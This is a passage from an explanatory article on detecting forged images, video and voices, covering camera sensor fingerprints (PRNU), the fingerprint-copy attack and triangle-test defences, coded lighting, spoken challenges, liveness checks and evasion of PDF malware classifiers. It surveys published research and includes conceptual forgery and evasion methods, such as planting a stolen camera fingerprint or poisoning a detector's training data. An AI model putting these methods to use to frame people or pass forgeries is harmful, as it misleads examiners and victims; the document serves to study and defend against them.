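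Kim and colleagues report no adversarial test. A face swap that keeps its source's soundtrack would also inherit the correct relation between voice level and distance. With a cloned voice, a forger could mix the speech so that its level follows the speaker's movements, as film sound editors routinely do. Real videos can also fail the check, because they note that the relation weakens when the microphone is close to the speaker, as a clip-on microphone is.

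### The ruler and the network

A person who marks a few lines by hand to check a picture's geometry is almost immune to the tiny pixel changes that fool neural networks, because those changes don't move the edge of a counter. To pass the check, a forger has to change what the picture shows, which isn't very hard for a single picture. The forger can avoid mirrors, shadows and long straight edges, crop out the ones that fail, generate many pictures and keep the best, or repair the edges with a tool like ControlVP. The examiner can also be wrong about the scene, for example by assuming that a real counter is parallel to the floor tiles when it isn't.

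An automated test can check millions of pictures, but it usually relies on neural networks that take pixels as input. Sarkar and colleagues withheld the picture from their final classifier, though this doesn't protect the line and shadow detectors that supply its input. An attacker might add faint noise that changes the line detector's output without visibly changing the picture, as Speth and colleagues did with heart-rate measurements. Sarkar and colleagues report no such attack on their classifiers. The gradient needed for the attack would be easy to get, since the PISA training already passed gradients through networks that outline objects and estimate depth.

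The network may also learn a shortcut instead of the physical constraint. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) presents a benchmark of pictures with deliberate physical errors and names a shortcut for each kind of error. A network that seems to detect a wrong shadow direction may be responding to the boundary where an editor pasted the shadow, and one that seems to detect a missing reflection may be responding to a change of texture in the mirror.

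Learned and geometric detectors can cover some of each other's weaknesses. A network could propose the lines, a fixed formula could compute where they meet, and a person could check that each line follows a visible edge. If a forger added faint noise to mislead the network, the person could see that the proposed lines match nothing in the picture. The forger would then have to get the geometry right, and could do so for every picture by training the generator on a vanishing-point score.

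## The noise pattern of a camera sensor

A generator that has learned perspective can apply it to any scene. Sensor noise is harder to forge because each camera adds its own pattern. To make a picture seem to come from a particular camera, a forger must reproduce that camera's pattern. Examiners have used these patterns since 2005 to link pictures to cameras, and prosecutors have presented the results in court.

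### Reading the pattern

A sensor is a grid of light-sensitive elements, one for each pixel. Because manufacturing is imperfect, some elements always record slightly too much light and others slightly too little. This fixed pattern is the sensor's *photo-response non-uniformity*, or PRNU. The standard model of a picture, which Kirchner (2022) sets out in *Sensor Fingerprints*, is

*I* = *I*<sub>0</sub>(1 + *K*) + θ.

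Here *I* is the recorded picture, *I*<sub>0</sub> is the picture a perfect sensor would have recorded, *K* is the fingerprint (one small number per pixel), and θ is all the other noise, which changes from picture to picture. Since *K* multiplies the light, the pattern is strong in bright areas and vanishes in black ones. It also vanishes where the light saturates the sensor.

To estimate *K*, an examiner runs a denoising filter on each picture and subtracts the result from the original. What remains, the *residual* *W*, contains the pattern, other noise, and traces of the scene that the filter failed to separate. The examiner then combines many pictures, pixel by pixel:

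estimate of *K* = Σ*WI* / Σ*I*².

Take a pixel that records 2% too much light, and suppose the filter works perfectly:

| | True brightness | Added by the pattern | Other noise | Recorded, *I* | Residual, *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 50 | +1 | +2 | 53 | 3 |
| Picture 2 | 100 | +2 | −1 | 101 | 1 |
| Picture 3 | 200 | +4 | +1 | 205 | 5 |

Σ*WI* is 3×53 + 1×101 + 5×205 = 1,285 and Σ*I*² is 55,035, so the estimate is 0.023, close to the true 0.02. Averaging *W*/*I* would give 0.030, because the noisy dark picture would count as much as the bright one. More pictures bring the estimate closer to the true value, but a few evenly lit ones, such as photographs of a blue sky, are usually enough.

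To test a questioned picture, the examiner correlates its residual with the estimated *K* times *I*, first at the correct alignment and then with one of the two shifted. The *peak-to-correlation energy*, or PCE, is the squared correlation at the correct alignment divided by the average squared correlation at the shifted alignments. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 1,048,576 pixels, so chance correlations are typically around 1/√1,048,576, or 0.001. A correlation of 0.02 at the correct alignment gives a PCE of about 420, and one of 0.005 gives about 26.

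Examiners usually declare a match when the score is above 60. That threshold comes from a 2009 test on more than a million images from several thousand cameras, in which it linked 97.62% of images to the right camera and gave a false match in 2.4 of every 100,000 comparisons. If the wrong alignments contained only random noise, a score of 60 would correspond to a peak nearly eight standard deviations above the mean, and chance would produce it less than once in a trillion comparisons. Most of the false matches must therefore have had another cause, such as a pattern that several cameras share.

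The PRNU test is more purely physical than the voice and pulse detectors because nobody trains it on fakes, and its threshold comes from genuine pictures taken by other cameras.

### What a match shows, and what its absence shows

A match shows that a file contains a particular sensor's noise pattern, usually because that camera took the picture. A picture straight from a generator matches no camera. But a photograph of a screen displaying a generated picture would carry the genuine pattern of the camera that took it, so a match does not show that the scene in front of the sensor was real.

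A missing match is much weaker evidence. The picture may be synthetic, heavily processed, or from a camera for which the examiner has no fingerprint. The test works only if the picture and the fingerprint line up pixel by pixel, so rotating a picture and rotating it back with a small error can hide the pattern. Martín-Rodríguez (2021), in *Testing Robustness of Camera Fingerprint (PRNU) Detectors*, tried this and other ordinary edits on two small collections, one with four cameras and one with six. Before any editing, the test named the wrong camera for 21% of pictures in the first collection and 25% in the second, probably because each fingerprint came from only a few photographs. The strongest combination of edits raised the error rates to 83% and 88%, no better than guessing.

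Some people have good reasons to remove the pattern, such as the journalists and whistleblowers Kirchner mentions, who need to stay anonymous. Kirchner also shows a picture in which software replaced small pieces with similar-looking ones from elsewhere in the picture. This reduced the PCE from 5,617 to 32 with little visible change.

A newsroom with an anonymous picture therefore learns little from PRNU. The test is more useful when somebody claims that a certain camera took the picture and the examiner can get that camera or other pictures from it. The examiner can then look for areas where the pattern is missing, which may show where someone pasted something in. These areas can't be very small, because in a window of 64 by 64 pixels, chance correlations are typically around 1/64, or 0.016, about twice the correlation that would pass the threshold in the million-pixel picture.

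### Phones that share a pattern

Phones now process pictures so heavily that both kinds of error have become more common. A phone may merge several exposures into one picture and shift parts of each to compensate for movement, so the pattern no longer lines up with the fingerprint. Social networks shrink and compress uploads, which weakens the pattern further. These changes cause missed matches, which examiners had long expected.

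Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, collected more than 33,000 Flickr photographs from 372 phones and 114 cameras, and found unexpected false matches when they compared photographs with fingerprints from other people's devices of the same model. At the threshold of 60, most iPhone models produced false matches in under 1% of comparisons, but the rate was 8.5% for the iPhone 11 Pro, 18.1% for the Samsung Galaxy S10 and 28.6% for the Huawei P20 Pro. It was 99.2% for one Fujifilm model, and the serial numbers stored in the files confirmed that the pictures came from different cameras. Raising the threshold would not solve the problem, because false matches often scored higher than the typical true match.

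Image-processing software causes some of these false matches. On the iPhone 11 Pro, most came from pictures taken in portrait mode, which blurs the background artificially. Butora and Bas (2024), in *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution*, traced others to a pattern that Adobe's software adds to photographs. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues (2025), in *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, found diagonal patterns in pictures from several Samsung phones and showed that using raw images, which skip the phone's processing, prevents the false matches.

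Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones*, asked whether the sensor's own pattern survives underneath. They used pictures from 30 recent phones and compared only phones of the same model running the same software. To remove whatever the whole group shares, they took each picture's score against a phone and subtracted its average score against the other phones in the group. The table gives the share of true matches they found at a threshold allowing 5% false matches.

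| Phone | Standard score | After the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 13.8% | 90.0% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro XL | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, largest group | 30.0% | 44.0% |

The iPhone figures are good evidence that the shared pattern hides the individual one without erasing it. The method is not ready for casework, as Loison and colleagues acknowledge. No group had more than six phones, and a false-match rate of 5% is far too high for a court. The true phone was also in every group, so its high score raised the average that they subtracted from each wrong phone's score. In a group of two, the subtraction amounts to picking the phone with the higher score. An investigator who has one suspect's phone and doesn't know who else might have taken the picture can't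 be sure that the true phone is in the group.

### Copying the pattern into another picture

The model that lets an examiner find the pattern also tells a forger how to add it. In the *fingerprint-copy attack*, the forger collects photographs that the victim has posted online, estimates *K* from them with the examiner's own formula, and multiplies it into a picture *J* from somewhere else:

*J*′ = *J*(1 + α*K*),

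where α sets the strength. In the earlier example, with α = 1, a pixel of brightness 100 would become about 102. The forger needs no access to the detector, no gradient and no queries. Even the estimation software is public, since Binghamton University's *Camera Fingerprint* page offers it in Matlab and Python. Kirchner considers it virtually impossible, under realistic assumptions, to stop a forger from getting a high score this way.

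Optimizing against a particular detector works less well here. Kirchner describes a neural network that removes fingerprints and was trained with one denoising filter built in. It was highly effective when the examiner used the same filter, but much less so when the examiner used the standard one. A copied fingerprint doesn't depend on the filter in this way, because it is the signal that every version of the test is designed to detect.

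A copied fingerprint still has to line up with the sensor it imitates. Bruno, Cattaneo and Capasso (2020), in *On the Reliability of the PNU for Source Camera Identification Tasks*, denoised pictures from 20 Nikon cameras and planted the other cameras' fingerprints in them. In 92% of cases, the camera whose fingerprint was planted scored highest. With four phones of different resolutions, they had to crop or resize the fingerprints, and only about 5% of the forgeries pointed to the wrong phone.

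In the Nikon pictures, the camera that actually took the picture usually ranked second, so an examiner who had that camera's fingerprint could notice that the picture carried two patterns. A generated picture has no earlier sensor pattern, so this clue would be absent.

### The triangle test

In *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* (2010), Goljan, Fridrich and Chen looked for ways to expose copied fingerprints, and in 2011 they published the *triangle test*, which relies on a flaw in the forger's estimate of *K*. Since no denoising filter is perfect, the residual of each stolen picture contains faint remains of its scene, and the formula adds those remains to the estimate. The forgery therefore shares both the sensor's pattern and a little scene content with each stolen picture. A genuine photograph shares only the pattern, as *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints*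 (2019) explains.

Fernández-Menduiña and Pérez-González (2020), in *On the Information Leakage of Camera Fingerprint Estimates*, measured how much information about the pictures remains in a fingerprint estimated from them. In a deliberately extreme case, they estimated a phone's fingerprint from 24 dark pictures and one ordinary picture containing text, and details of the ordinary picture were visible in the result. For every camera, less information leaked when they used 50 pictures instead of 26. They were concerned that police forces exchanging fingerprints might reveal something about the sensitive photographs used to estimate them.

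The test has three corners: the questioned picture, one of the victim's own pictures, and a clean fingerprint that the victim makes with the camera. Suppose the residuals of both pictures have a correlation of 0.05 with the clean fingerprint. If the pattern is all they share, their correlation with each other should be about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. A measured value of 0.008 in a million-pixel picture would be more than five times the typical chance deviation too high, which suggests that the forger used that picture. (The real test corrects this prediction with a straight line fitted to pictures that the forger did not use.)

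The victim can test each picture separately or pool the evidence from all of them. Pooling doesn't reveal which pictures the forger used, but it can detect a forgery even when its link to each picture is weak.

### A better copy and a better test

A forger can weaken the links by stealing more pictures, since each then contributes a smaller part of the estimate. Li, Luo and colleagues (2017) added another way in *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack*. Each part of the forged picture draws on a different random selection of the stolen pictures, so no single one leaves traces across the whole forgery. The table shows the share of stolen pictures that the individual triangle test recognized when set to flag one unused picture in a thousand.

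| Stolen pictures | Basic copy | Dispersed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 97% |
| 100 | 92% | 54% |
| 300 | 67% | 7% |

At least 99% of these forgeries still passed as the victim's photographs.

Even in the last row, a victim who checked all the candidates would see that something was wrong. The test flagged 7% of the 300 pictures, about 22, and chance alone would flag fewer than one. This is why the pooled test held up better. The dispersed copy lowered the pooled test's detection rate by 10 points on average with 100 stolen pictures and by 30 points with 300. A fainter copy is a more serious problem for the victim. When Li, Luo and colleagues reduced the strength, the individual test recognized under 1% of the 300 pictures, about three of them, and 93% of the forgeries still passed as the victim's.

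*An Improved Statistic for the Pooled Triangle Test against PRNU-Copy Attack* (Barni, Santoyo García and Tondi, 2018) corrects an inefficiency in the pooled test. The original test added up squared deviations from the predicted correlations, so a correlation that was too low counted as much as one that was too high. Copying only makes correlations too high, so the new statistic keeps the sign of each deviation. If each of 1,000 pictures lay 0.3 standard deviations above its prediction, the sum of squares would rise about 2 standard deviations above normal, which is easy to miss, while the signed sum would rise about 9.

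Their experiments fit this. In the hardest case, where the forger had used all 1,000 public pictures and the questioned picture was small, the original pooled test caught 8% of forgeries and the signed one caught 95%, with false alarms at 3%. However, the forger used the basic copy. Barni and colleagues write that earlier refinements of the attack lose most of their effect against pooled tests, but they do not report testing the new statistic against the dispersed copy.

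The victim also needs the pictures that the forger used. Barni and colleagues assumed that the victim knew every picture available to the forger, but people lose old photographs and forget old accounts. The triangle test also doesn't help when the false match comes from a phone's processing, because there is no forgery to detect. On the iPhones running iOS 26.1, 5% of comparisons with somebody else's phone scored above 1,527, so a person could come under suspicion this way.

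### The toolkit of November 2026

Few examiners have been able to test how their own software handles this attack. Geradts (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, released an open toolkit that contains the basic copy and a version of the triangle test but leaves out refinements designed to evade the test. The demonstration ran 100 trials on simulated sensors of 128 by 128 pixels. In each trial, the attacker estimated a fingerprint from ten pictures and planted it in a picture from another sensor, just strongly enough to reach a PCE of 60. A pixel typically changed by about 0.1% of the brightness range, far too little to see.

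The toolkit's triangle test separated the forgeries from innocent pictures with an AUC of 0.999. It caught every forgery at a 5% false-alarm rate, with a threshold set from the innocent pictures' scores. Geradts warns against using a fixed cut-off instead. The toolkit reports how many standard deviations a picture's score lies above those of a comparison group of 20 unrelated pictures, and the conventional cut-off of three would have wrongly flagged 13% of the innocent pictures.

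The AUC is less informative than it seems, because the innocent pictures came from the attacker's camera and had never carried the victim's pattern. The ordinary PCE already rejects such pictures without the triangle test. The hard task is to tell a forgery from a genuine photograph taken with the victim's camera, and the demonstration includes no such photographs.

The toolkit's version of the test may well fail to tell a forgery from a genuine photograph taken with the victim's camera. It multiplies the questioned picture's correlations with two of the victim's pictures by the correlation between those two. A genuine photograph shares the sensor's pattern with both, so it would probably score high too. The 2011 test avoids this by first working out how much correlation the shared pattern explains. Barni and colleagues used genuine photographs from the victim's camera as their innocent cases,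 so their results are the better guide. Geradts presents the demonstration as evidence of the mechanism and says that its thresholds do not carry over to casework.

### A part of the fingerprint the forger never sees

The formula is public, so the victim's advantage is better data. The victim has the camera and can photograph a blue sky to get a clean fingerprint, while the forger has to work from ordinary pictures of scenes. Kirchner describes a defence that widens this gap. The sensor's pattern is spread fairly evenly over coarse and fine detail in an uncompressed picture, but JPEG compression removes mostly fine detail. If the victim has only ever published JPEGs at a quality setting of about 85, the forger's estimate lacks the fine part of the fingerprint, and as of 2022 nobody had found a practical way to recover it.

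The victim can therefore check a supposedly uncompressed picture for the fine part of the fingerprint, which works as a secret, much like a random pattern of light that a defender casts on a scene. The secret is lost if the victim ever posts uncompressed pictures. The check also fails if the forger presents the forgery as a JPEG, which is how most people share photographs. An examiner could then ask for the uncompressed original, but many genuine photographs don't have one.

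### Learned camera traces

Cameras leave other traces besides PRNU. In most cameras, a colour filter lets each sensor element record only red, green or blue, and software fills in the two missing colour values from neighbouring pixels. Verdoliva (2020), in *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*, explains that this step, called *demosaicing*, leaves a faint periodic pattern that cameras of the same model share and that differs between models. Popescu and Farid proposed a test for it in 2005.

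*Noiseprint* learns these traces with a neural network. In *Camera-based Image Forgery Localization using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cozzolino and Verdoliva (2018) trained the network on pairs of image patches to produce similar residuals when both patches came from the same camera model and the same position in the image, and different residuals otherwise. They used 125 cameras of 70 models. Unlike most learned detectors, the network was trained only on genuine photographs, so it could not learn artifacts specific to particular fakes.

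Cozzolino and Verdoliva tested noiseprint on 300 pictures with pasted-in areas, taken with four camera models that were not in its training data. It located the altered pixels with an AUC of 0.967, compared with 0.876 for PRNU. It worked better with one reference picture than PRNU did with 200. It did less well on pictures in raw format, because all its training pictures were JPEGs. They did not test it under attack.

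Geradts describes *SpoC*, a 2021 method that trains a generator to give an image the traces of a chosen camera model. It fooled neural networks that identify camera models and also detectors of generated images, including ones it had not trained against. SpoC adds no estimate computed from stolen pictures, which leaves much less for the triangle test to detect, and Geradts considers a detector for such forgeries the main open problem. SpoC imitates a camera model rather than an individual camera, so a forger who wanted to frame one person would still need the fingerprint of that person's camera. Geradts also cites a 2025 study that transfers individual fingerprints into AI-generated images.

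Newer detectors train on demosaicing or other camera traces in the hope that generators will not reproduce them, but no one appears to have published a test of whether these detectors withstand attack better than ordinary classifiers. They might do better against a forger who doesn't know about them, since attacks transfer poorly between detectors that measure different things. They offer little extra protection against a forger who does know, because the forger can use the gradient of a neural network trained on camera traces just as with any other network. A forger who repaints part of a photograph can also restore the original pixels everywhere else.

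They also lack the advantage that PRNU gives the victim. To learn the traces of a camera model, a forger can buy the camera.

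## Coded light, spoken challenges and live checks

Anyone with enough photographs from a camera can estimate its noise pattern. A defender who controls the room where people are filming, or who is on a live call with the speaker, can instead create a new secret each time or ask for something the forger could not have prepared.

### Lamps that flicker in code

*Noise-Coded Illumination* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to hide a code in a room's lighting. A small controller makes each lamp flicker very slightly in a random-looking sequence that only the defender knows. Every camera in the room records the flicker, so the method suits speeches and interviews, where the organizers control the lights but not the cameras.

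Suppose a lamp has a steady brightness *L* and the code adds *c*(*t*) in frame *t*. A pixel showing a surface that reflects a share *r* of the light records

*y*(*t*) = (*L* + *c*(*t*))*r* + noise.

The defender recovers *r* by multiplying each frame by the code:

*r* ≈ Σ*c*(*t*)*y*(*t*) / Σ*c*(*t*)².

The code averages zero, so the steady light cancels, and the noise mostly averages out. If *L* = 100, *r* = 0.5 and the code is +1, −1, −1, +1, the pixel records 50.5, 49.5, 49.5 and 50.5. Multiplying each reading by its code value and adding the results gives 50.5 − 49.5 − 49.5 + 50.5 = 2, and dividing by 4 gives 0.5, which is *r*. If a forger pastes in an object with a constant brightness of 50, the sum is 0.

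Repeating this for every pixel gives a *code image*, which shows the scene as that lamp alone would light it. Pasted objects usually appear black. If several lamps carry uncorrelated codes, each lamp gives a separate code image. Michael and colleagues edited a stuffed animal onto the table in a video of a conference room with a coded lamp and a coded monitor. The animal reflected no coded light and cast no shadow in either code image.

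Multiplying by the wrong stretch of the code gives a sum near zero, so the defender can also work out when each part of a video was filmed. A cut shows up as a jump in time. In a staged television interview, the researchers spliced in remarks from an earlier sound check to reverse the speaker's meaning, and the code showed that the answers were filmed before the questions.

The lamps' brightness varies mostly between 2 and 9 times a second, and the changes are so small that more than 100 people at a public event did not notice them. The defender compensates for the weak signal with a long stretch of video, typically 450 frames, or 15 seconds at 30 frames a second. If the code changes a pixel by 0.5 brightness levels and the noise changes it by 2, the signal over 450 frames is about 0.5 × √450 / 2 = 5.3 times as strong as the remaining noise.

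The method worked in nine real scenes, including a lecture hall and a sunlit outdoor area, and on videos compressed by popular hosting sites. The researchers measured how clearly the code comes through, but not how often an examiner would catch an edit or wrongly flag a genuine video.

### A forger who knows about the lamps

The flicker looks like slight extra noise to a forger who doesn't know the code. A fake might be indistinguishable from a real video to everyone else and still be easy for the holder of the code to detect. The total variation distance between real and fake videos limits how well any detector can perform, and the secret code increases that distance only for the defender.

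Every coded video contains the secret code, so a forger who knows the method can try to estimate the code from the footage and apply it to the new content. Michael and colleagues tried several such attacks, which tended to leave visible errors. An imperfect estimate either leaves traces of the original scene in the code image or makes the new content inconsistent with its surroundings. Unlike a camera's noise pattern, a code estimated from one event can't be reused at the next.

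Michael and colleagues argue that even if a forger obtains the exact code, the forgery remains harder than an ordinary one, because the forger must create a believable picture of the scene under each lamp separately. This is an argument, not a test result, and it depends on generators staying poor at lighting, as Giroux and colleagues found they currently are.

A forger without the code can still recolour objects undetected, but can't add or move them. Multiplying a pixel by a constant in every frame changes the steady light and the flicker in the same proportion, so the result matches a video of a surface with a different colour. The paper mentions a 2020 fake in which somebody altered a sign so that Joe Biden seemed to greet the wrong state. Lettering on a flat sign is only a pattern of colour, so a careful forger might get a similar edit past the check, although brightening dark pixels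 would also amplify their noise.

Face swaps may be another weak point, because a swap made from coded footage might inherit some of the flicker, just as the swaps Seibold and colleagues made inherited a heartbeat signal. Michael and colleagues include a deepfake among their examples, but one example isn't enough to tell how often this would happen.

The method is inconclusive for surfaces that are very dark, overexposed or out of reach of the coded lamps. Constant movement blurs the code image. Sunlight adds so much noise that the ordinary alignment failed outdoors, and the researchers had to search for shaded patches where the code was stronger. Heavy compression destroys the code images before the timing, so an examiner may be able to find a cut but not a pasted object.

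### Asking a caller to whisper

A forger on a live call has no time to repair mistakes. *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) uses this against impostors whose software converts their speech into another person's voice as they talk. The recipient asks the caller to say a given sentence in an unusual way, such as in a whisper or with a hand cupped over the mouth. The list of tasks is public, but the caller doesn't know in advance which task or sentence will come up.

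The researchers recorded 100 people doing 20 such tasks, then used FreeVC, an open-source voice converter, to turn each person's recordings into the voices of the other 99. This gave 1.6 million fakes. They scored each recording by

[(1 − *C*) + *W* + (1 − *Q*/5)] / 3,

where *C* is 1 if a classifier judges that the caller did the task and 0 if not, *W* is the share of the words' information that was lost, and *Q* is an automatic rating of sound quality out of 5. A cloned whisper that comes out as ordinary speech, with *W* = 0.3 and *Q* = 3, scores (1 + 0.3 + 0.4)/3 = 0.57. A clear genuine recording with *C* = 1, *W* = 0.05 and *Q* = 4.5 scores 0.05. The machine calls anything above 0.25 fake.

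The task classifiers were trained only on genuine recordings, but the researchers kept the ten tasks that best exposed the fakes, so the choice of tasks was fitted to FreeVC. The machine's AUC was 0.887 over those ten tasks, compared with 0.56 for ordinary speech. For two other research converters, it was 0.88 over the same tasks.

People then judged a smaller set, half real and half fake. The researchers made this set hard by choosing good-quality fakes that closely matched the target's voice. The table shows some of the tasks. The last column is for a combined system that uses the machine's judgment instead of the listener's whenever the machine is more confident.

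| What the caller does | Machine, AUC on all recordings | People alone, accuracy | People and machine, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks normally | 0.56 | 52.2% | 88.4% |
| Speaks with a still mouth | 0.85 | 58.8% | 71.1% |
| Says foreign words | 0.97 | 58.5% | 85.4% |
| Whispers | 0.92 | 69.6% | 81.7% |
| Cups a hand over the mouth | 0.97 | 84.9% | 93.9% |
| Talks over instrumental music | 0.98 | 89.2% | 95.1% |

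Mittal and colleagues report that people alone were right 72.6% of the time, the machine alone 87.7%, and the combined system 84.5%. The figure for people includes ordinary speech, where listeners were close to guessing. Listeners averaged 74.6% on the ten tasks alone, so the tasks helped them a good deal. Involving people lowered the machine's accuracy, but the researchers accept this because they want people to keep control of the decision. Listeners still decided 56% of cases in the combined system.

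The 88.4% for ordinary speech is odd. The machine and the listeners could each barely tell real from fake there, yet together they did better than on most of the tasks. The paper doesn't explain why, so the gain from combining people and machines is less certain than the gain from the tasks.

Even 84.5% is low for a call centre. If the errors fall equally on real and fake callers, the system would flag about 155 of every 1,000 genuine callers. A centre could ask flagged callers to do a second task, which takes about six seconds, but someone who struggles with one task may well struggle with the next. Mittal and colleagues say the thresholds would need adjusting for people with speech impediments.

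### How long a spoken task lasts

Mittal and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their claim that some audio task will always defeat a cloned voice because the software does not simulate the physics of speech. Six of the nine tasks that an earlier study proposed no longer worked well against FreeVC. Mittal and colleagues also attribute FreeVC's trouble with high-pitched speech to a lack of high voices in its training data. The same kind of gap stopped early face swaps from blinking, and developers can fill it without simulating physics.

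The test did not include a forger who had prepared for the tasks. Talking over music works because the converter garbles the music along with the voice, but a forger could add the music after the conversion. Cupping a hand over the mouth mostly muffles the sound, which ordinary audio software can imitate. Whispering seems more robust because the converter itself has to produce speech without the buzz of the vocal cords.

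Real-time voice conversion has improved since then. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) reports streaming systems with delays below 100 milliseconds, short enough for natural conversation. There seems to be no published test of the PITCH tasks on these systems. Mittal and colleagues did not test commercial services such as ElevenLabs, and they converted saved recordings instead of live calls. A live converter must produce sound after receiving less of each sentence, so it might do worse than FreeVC did, while a newer model might do better. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how well the tasks work now.

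### A mouth near the microphone

Many voice-authentication systems also run a *liveness check*, which tests whether a living person is speaking into the microphone. Shiota, Villavicencio and colleagues (2015), in *Voice liveness detection algorithms based on pop noise caused by human breath*, look for the thump of air a nearby mouth sends into a microphone, for example on the letter *p*. A loudspeaker playing a recording reproduces this thump poorly. Other checks use the phone as a sensor. Zhang, Tan and Yang, in *Hearing Your Voice is Not Enough*, check for the movements a mouth makes while speaking.

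Breath is a physical signal, but detecting it depends on how the person holds the phone. Gupta, Chodingala and Patil note that the breath must reach a closely placed microphone, and they report 62% accuracy for the standard method they set out to improve. Mochizuki, Shiota and Kiya (2018), in *Voice liveness detection using phoneme-based pop-noise detector for speaker verification*, note that performance also varies with the type of microphone and the phrase.

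VoicePop, a detector of this kind, was 93.5% accurate in its original test on 18 people. *SyntheticPop* (Jamdar and Belman, 2025) rebuilt it and tested it on ASVspoof 2019, where it was 69% accurate. Always answering "fake" would have been 90% accurate, because 90% of the test clips were fake. The test wasn't fair to VoicePop, though, because it was designed to catch replayed recordings, and the clip counts match the part of ASVspoof that has synthetic and converted speech but no replayed recordings.

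They also attacked the detector by adding a low hum to a fifth of its training clips and labelling those clips as real. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 14%, but the untampered version, trained on fewer clips to save time, was already worse than guessing. That version caught 39% of fakes and passed 21% of real clips. After the attack, the detector passed all the real clips and 96% of the fakes. The result confirms that somebody who can alter the training data can make the detector accept almost anything, but it provides little evidence about how the check performs in normal use.

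The follow-up, Jamdar and Belman's *Pop Goes the Verifier* (2026), is more relevant to forgery. They modified a vocoder to add a short burst of low-frequency noise wherever the script has a consonant like *p* or *t*. They again used the clips to corrupt training rather than to fool a finished detector. Still, a synthesizer can evidently put pops in the right places, and a forger who feeds sound directly into a call needs no mouth or microphone to produce them.

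Liveness checks are also poorly suited to the impostors in the PITCH study, who, as Mittal and colleagues point out, are live people who can hold a conversation. A check running on the impostor's own phone can detect a real mouth and real breath before software changes the voice.

### A real voice through a plastic tube

An impostor may not need software to imitate a voice. In *Tubes Among Us* (Ahmed, Wani and colleagues, 2022; presented at USENIX Security 2023), people spoke through ordinary plastic tubes. A tube strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, much as the throat does, so it can shift a voice towards somebody else's. The researchers attacked *speaker identification* systems, which compare a voice with those of enrolled people and name the closest match. They modelled each tube as a filter and searched for dimensions that made a system mistake the speaker for a chosen victim,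 using only the scores the system returned.

Fourteen volunteers then spoke through three real tubes. On average, 61.6% of the impersonations the model had predicted also worked live. Twelve of the volunteers watched videos of the same kind of target and tried to imitate the person without a tube. They succeeded in 6.2% of attempts.

From the volunteers' recordings, the model found an average of 163 victims per speaker among the 7,205 people enrolled in one system, so the chance of passing as any given person was about 2%, not 61.6%. The attack therefore suits someone trying to get into any account better than someone targeting a particular person. Finding a match also takes many queries, which a bank could limit.

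Ahmed and colleagues tested five detectors of fake speech on the recordings. When set to accept all ordinary live speech, the best detector also accepted 77% of the speech from the tubes. Training on tube recordings cut this to 19%. When they left the volunteers' tubes out of the training, its rate was 22%, but another detector's rate rose from 34% to 68%, so some of the improvement came from learning particular tubes.

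Human listeners were harder to fool. When they compared the tube speech with the victim's real voice, they thought it was the same person 16% of the time and were unsure 12% of the time. They found 63% of the clips unnatural. A bank clerk might therefore have noticed something that the software missed.

The detectors were right to accept the tube speech as live, since a living person had produced it and no computer had altered the sound. But the bank needed to know whether the speaker was the account holder, and a liveness check can't establish that. Other physical tests would run into similar trouble. The vocal-tract detector, for example, would measure the throat and the tube together. A breath check might have done better, since a long tube keeps the mouth away from the microphone, but Ahmed and colleagues did not try one.

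Coded light has the same limitation. It can show that a person stood under the lamps when the camera was running, but it would not distinguish a convincing lookalike from the real person.

### Recordings that nobody prepared for

Coded light and spoken challenges only help if the defender acts before or during the recording. A defender can't add a code to the lamps in a video from 2015 or ask the speaker in a leaked phone call to whisper. Neither method helps a newsroom check an anonymous clip of a politician, unless the clip was supposedly filmed somewhere with coded lights. A missing code would then be suspicious, though extreme compression can also remove it. A forger can avoid this check by setting the fake somewhere without coded lights, such as a hotel corridor.

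Coded light can still help with recordings disputed years later, if somebody keeps the codes. Michael and colleagues leave open who should hold them and how an examiner should present the evidence. Publishing a code would let anyone check a video, but it would also give forgers the flicker to copy. If the venue keeps the code secret, the public has to trust whoever runs the venue, which may be the politician's own campaign.

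## Checks an attacker cannot satisfy without giving up the attack

Coded lamps and spoken challenges depend on a secret that the defender creates before or during the recording. A check can also keep working because attackers could pass it only by giving up what they want. The best tests of this idea come from outside media forensics and involve malicious PDF files, fake cars planted in a self-driving car's laser sensor data, and false readings in a water-treatment plant.

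### PDF files that must still work

A PDF file is a collection of objects, such as pages and scripts, linked in a tree. In a malicious PDF, some of these objects run the attacker's code when somebody opens the file. Classifiers are used to detect such files without opening them. The classifier SL2013 records which of 6,087 common paths through the tree are present. Its successor, Hidost, merges similar paths and uses 961.

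In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) attacked the classifiers SL2013 and Hidost with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious file until the classifier scores it as harmless. A *sandbox*, an isolated computer that opens the file and records what happens, confirms that the altered file still does harm. In a test on 100 malicious files, SL2013 withstood the attack on 16 and Hidost on 2.

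Adversarial training is the usual remedy, but running EvadeML in every round is slow. Defenders normally train against a simplified attacker who doesn't edit files at all. This attacker starts from the list of paths in a malicious file, *x*<sub>M</sub>, and looks for an altered list *x* that minimizes

*f*(*x*) + λ*c*(*x*<sub>M</sub>, *x*),

where *f* is the classifier's score, *c* counts the altered entries, and λ sets the cost of each alteration. Training this way raised the share of files on which EvadeML failed to 62% for SL2013 and 70% for Hidost. But the simplified attacker may remove anything, including the script that does the harm, so some of the training goes into stopping files that would never have worked.

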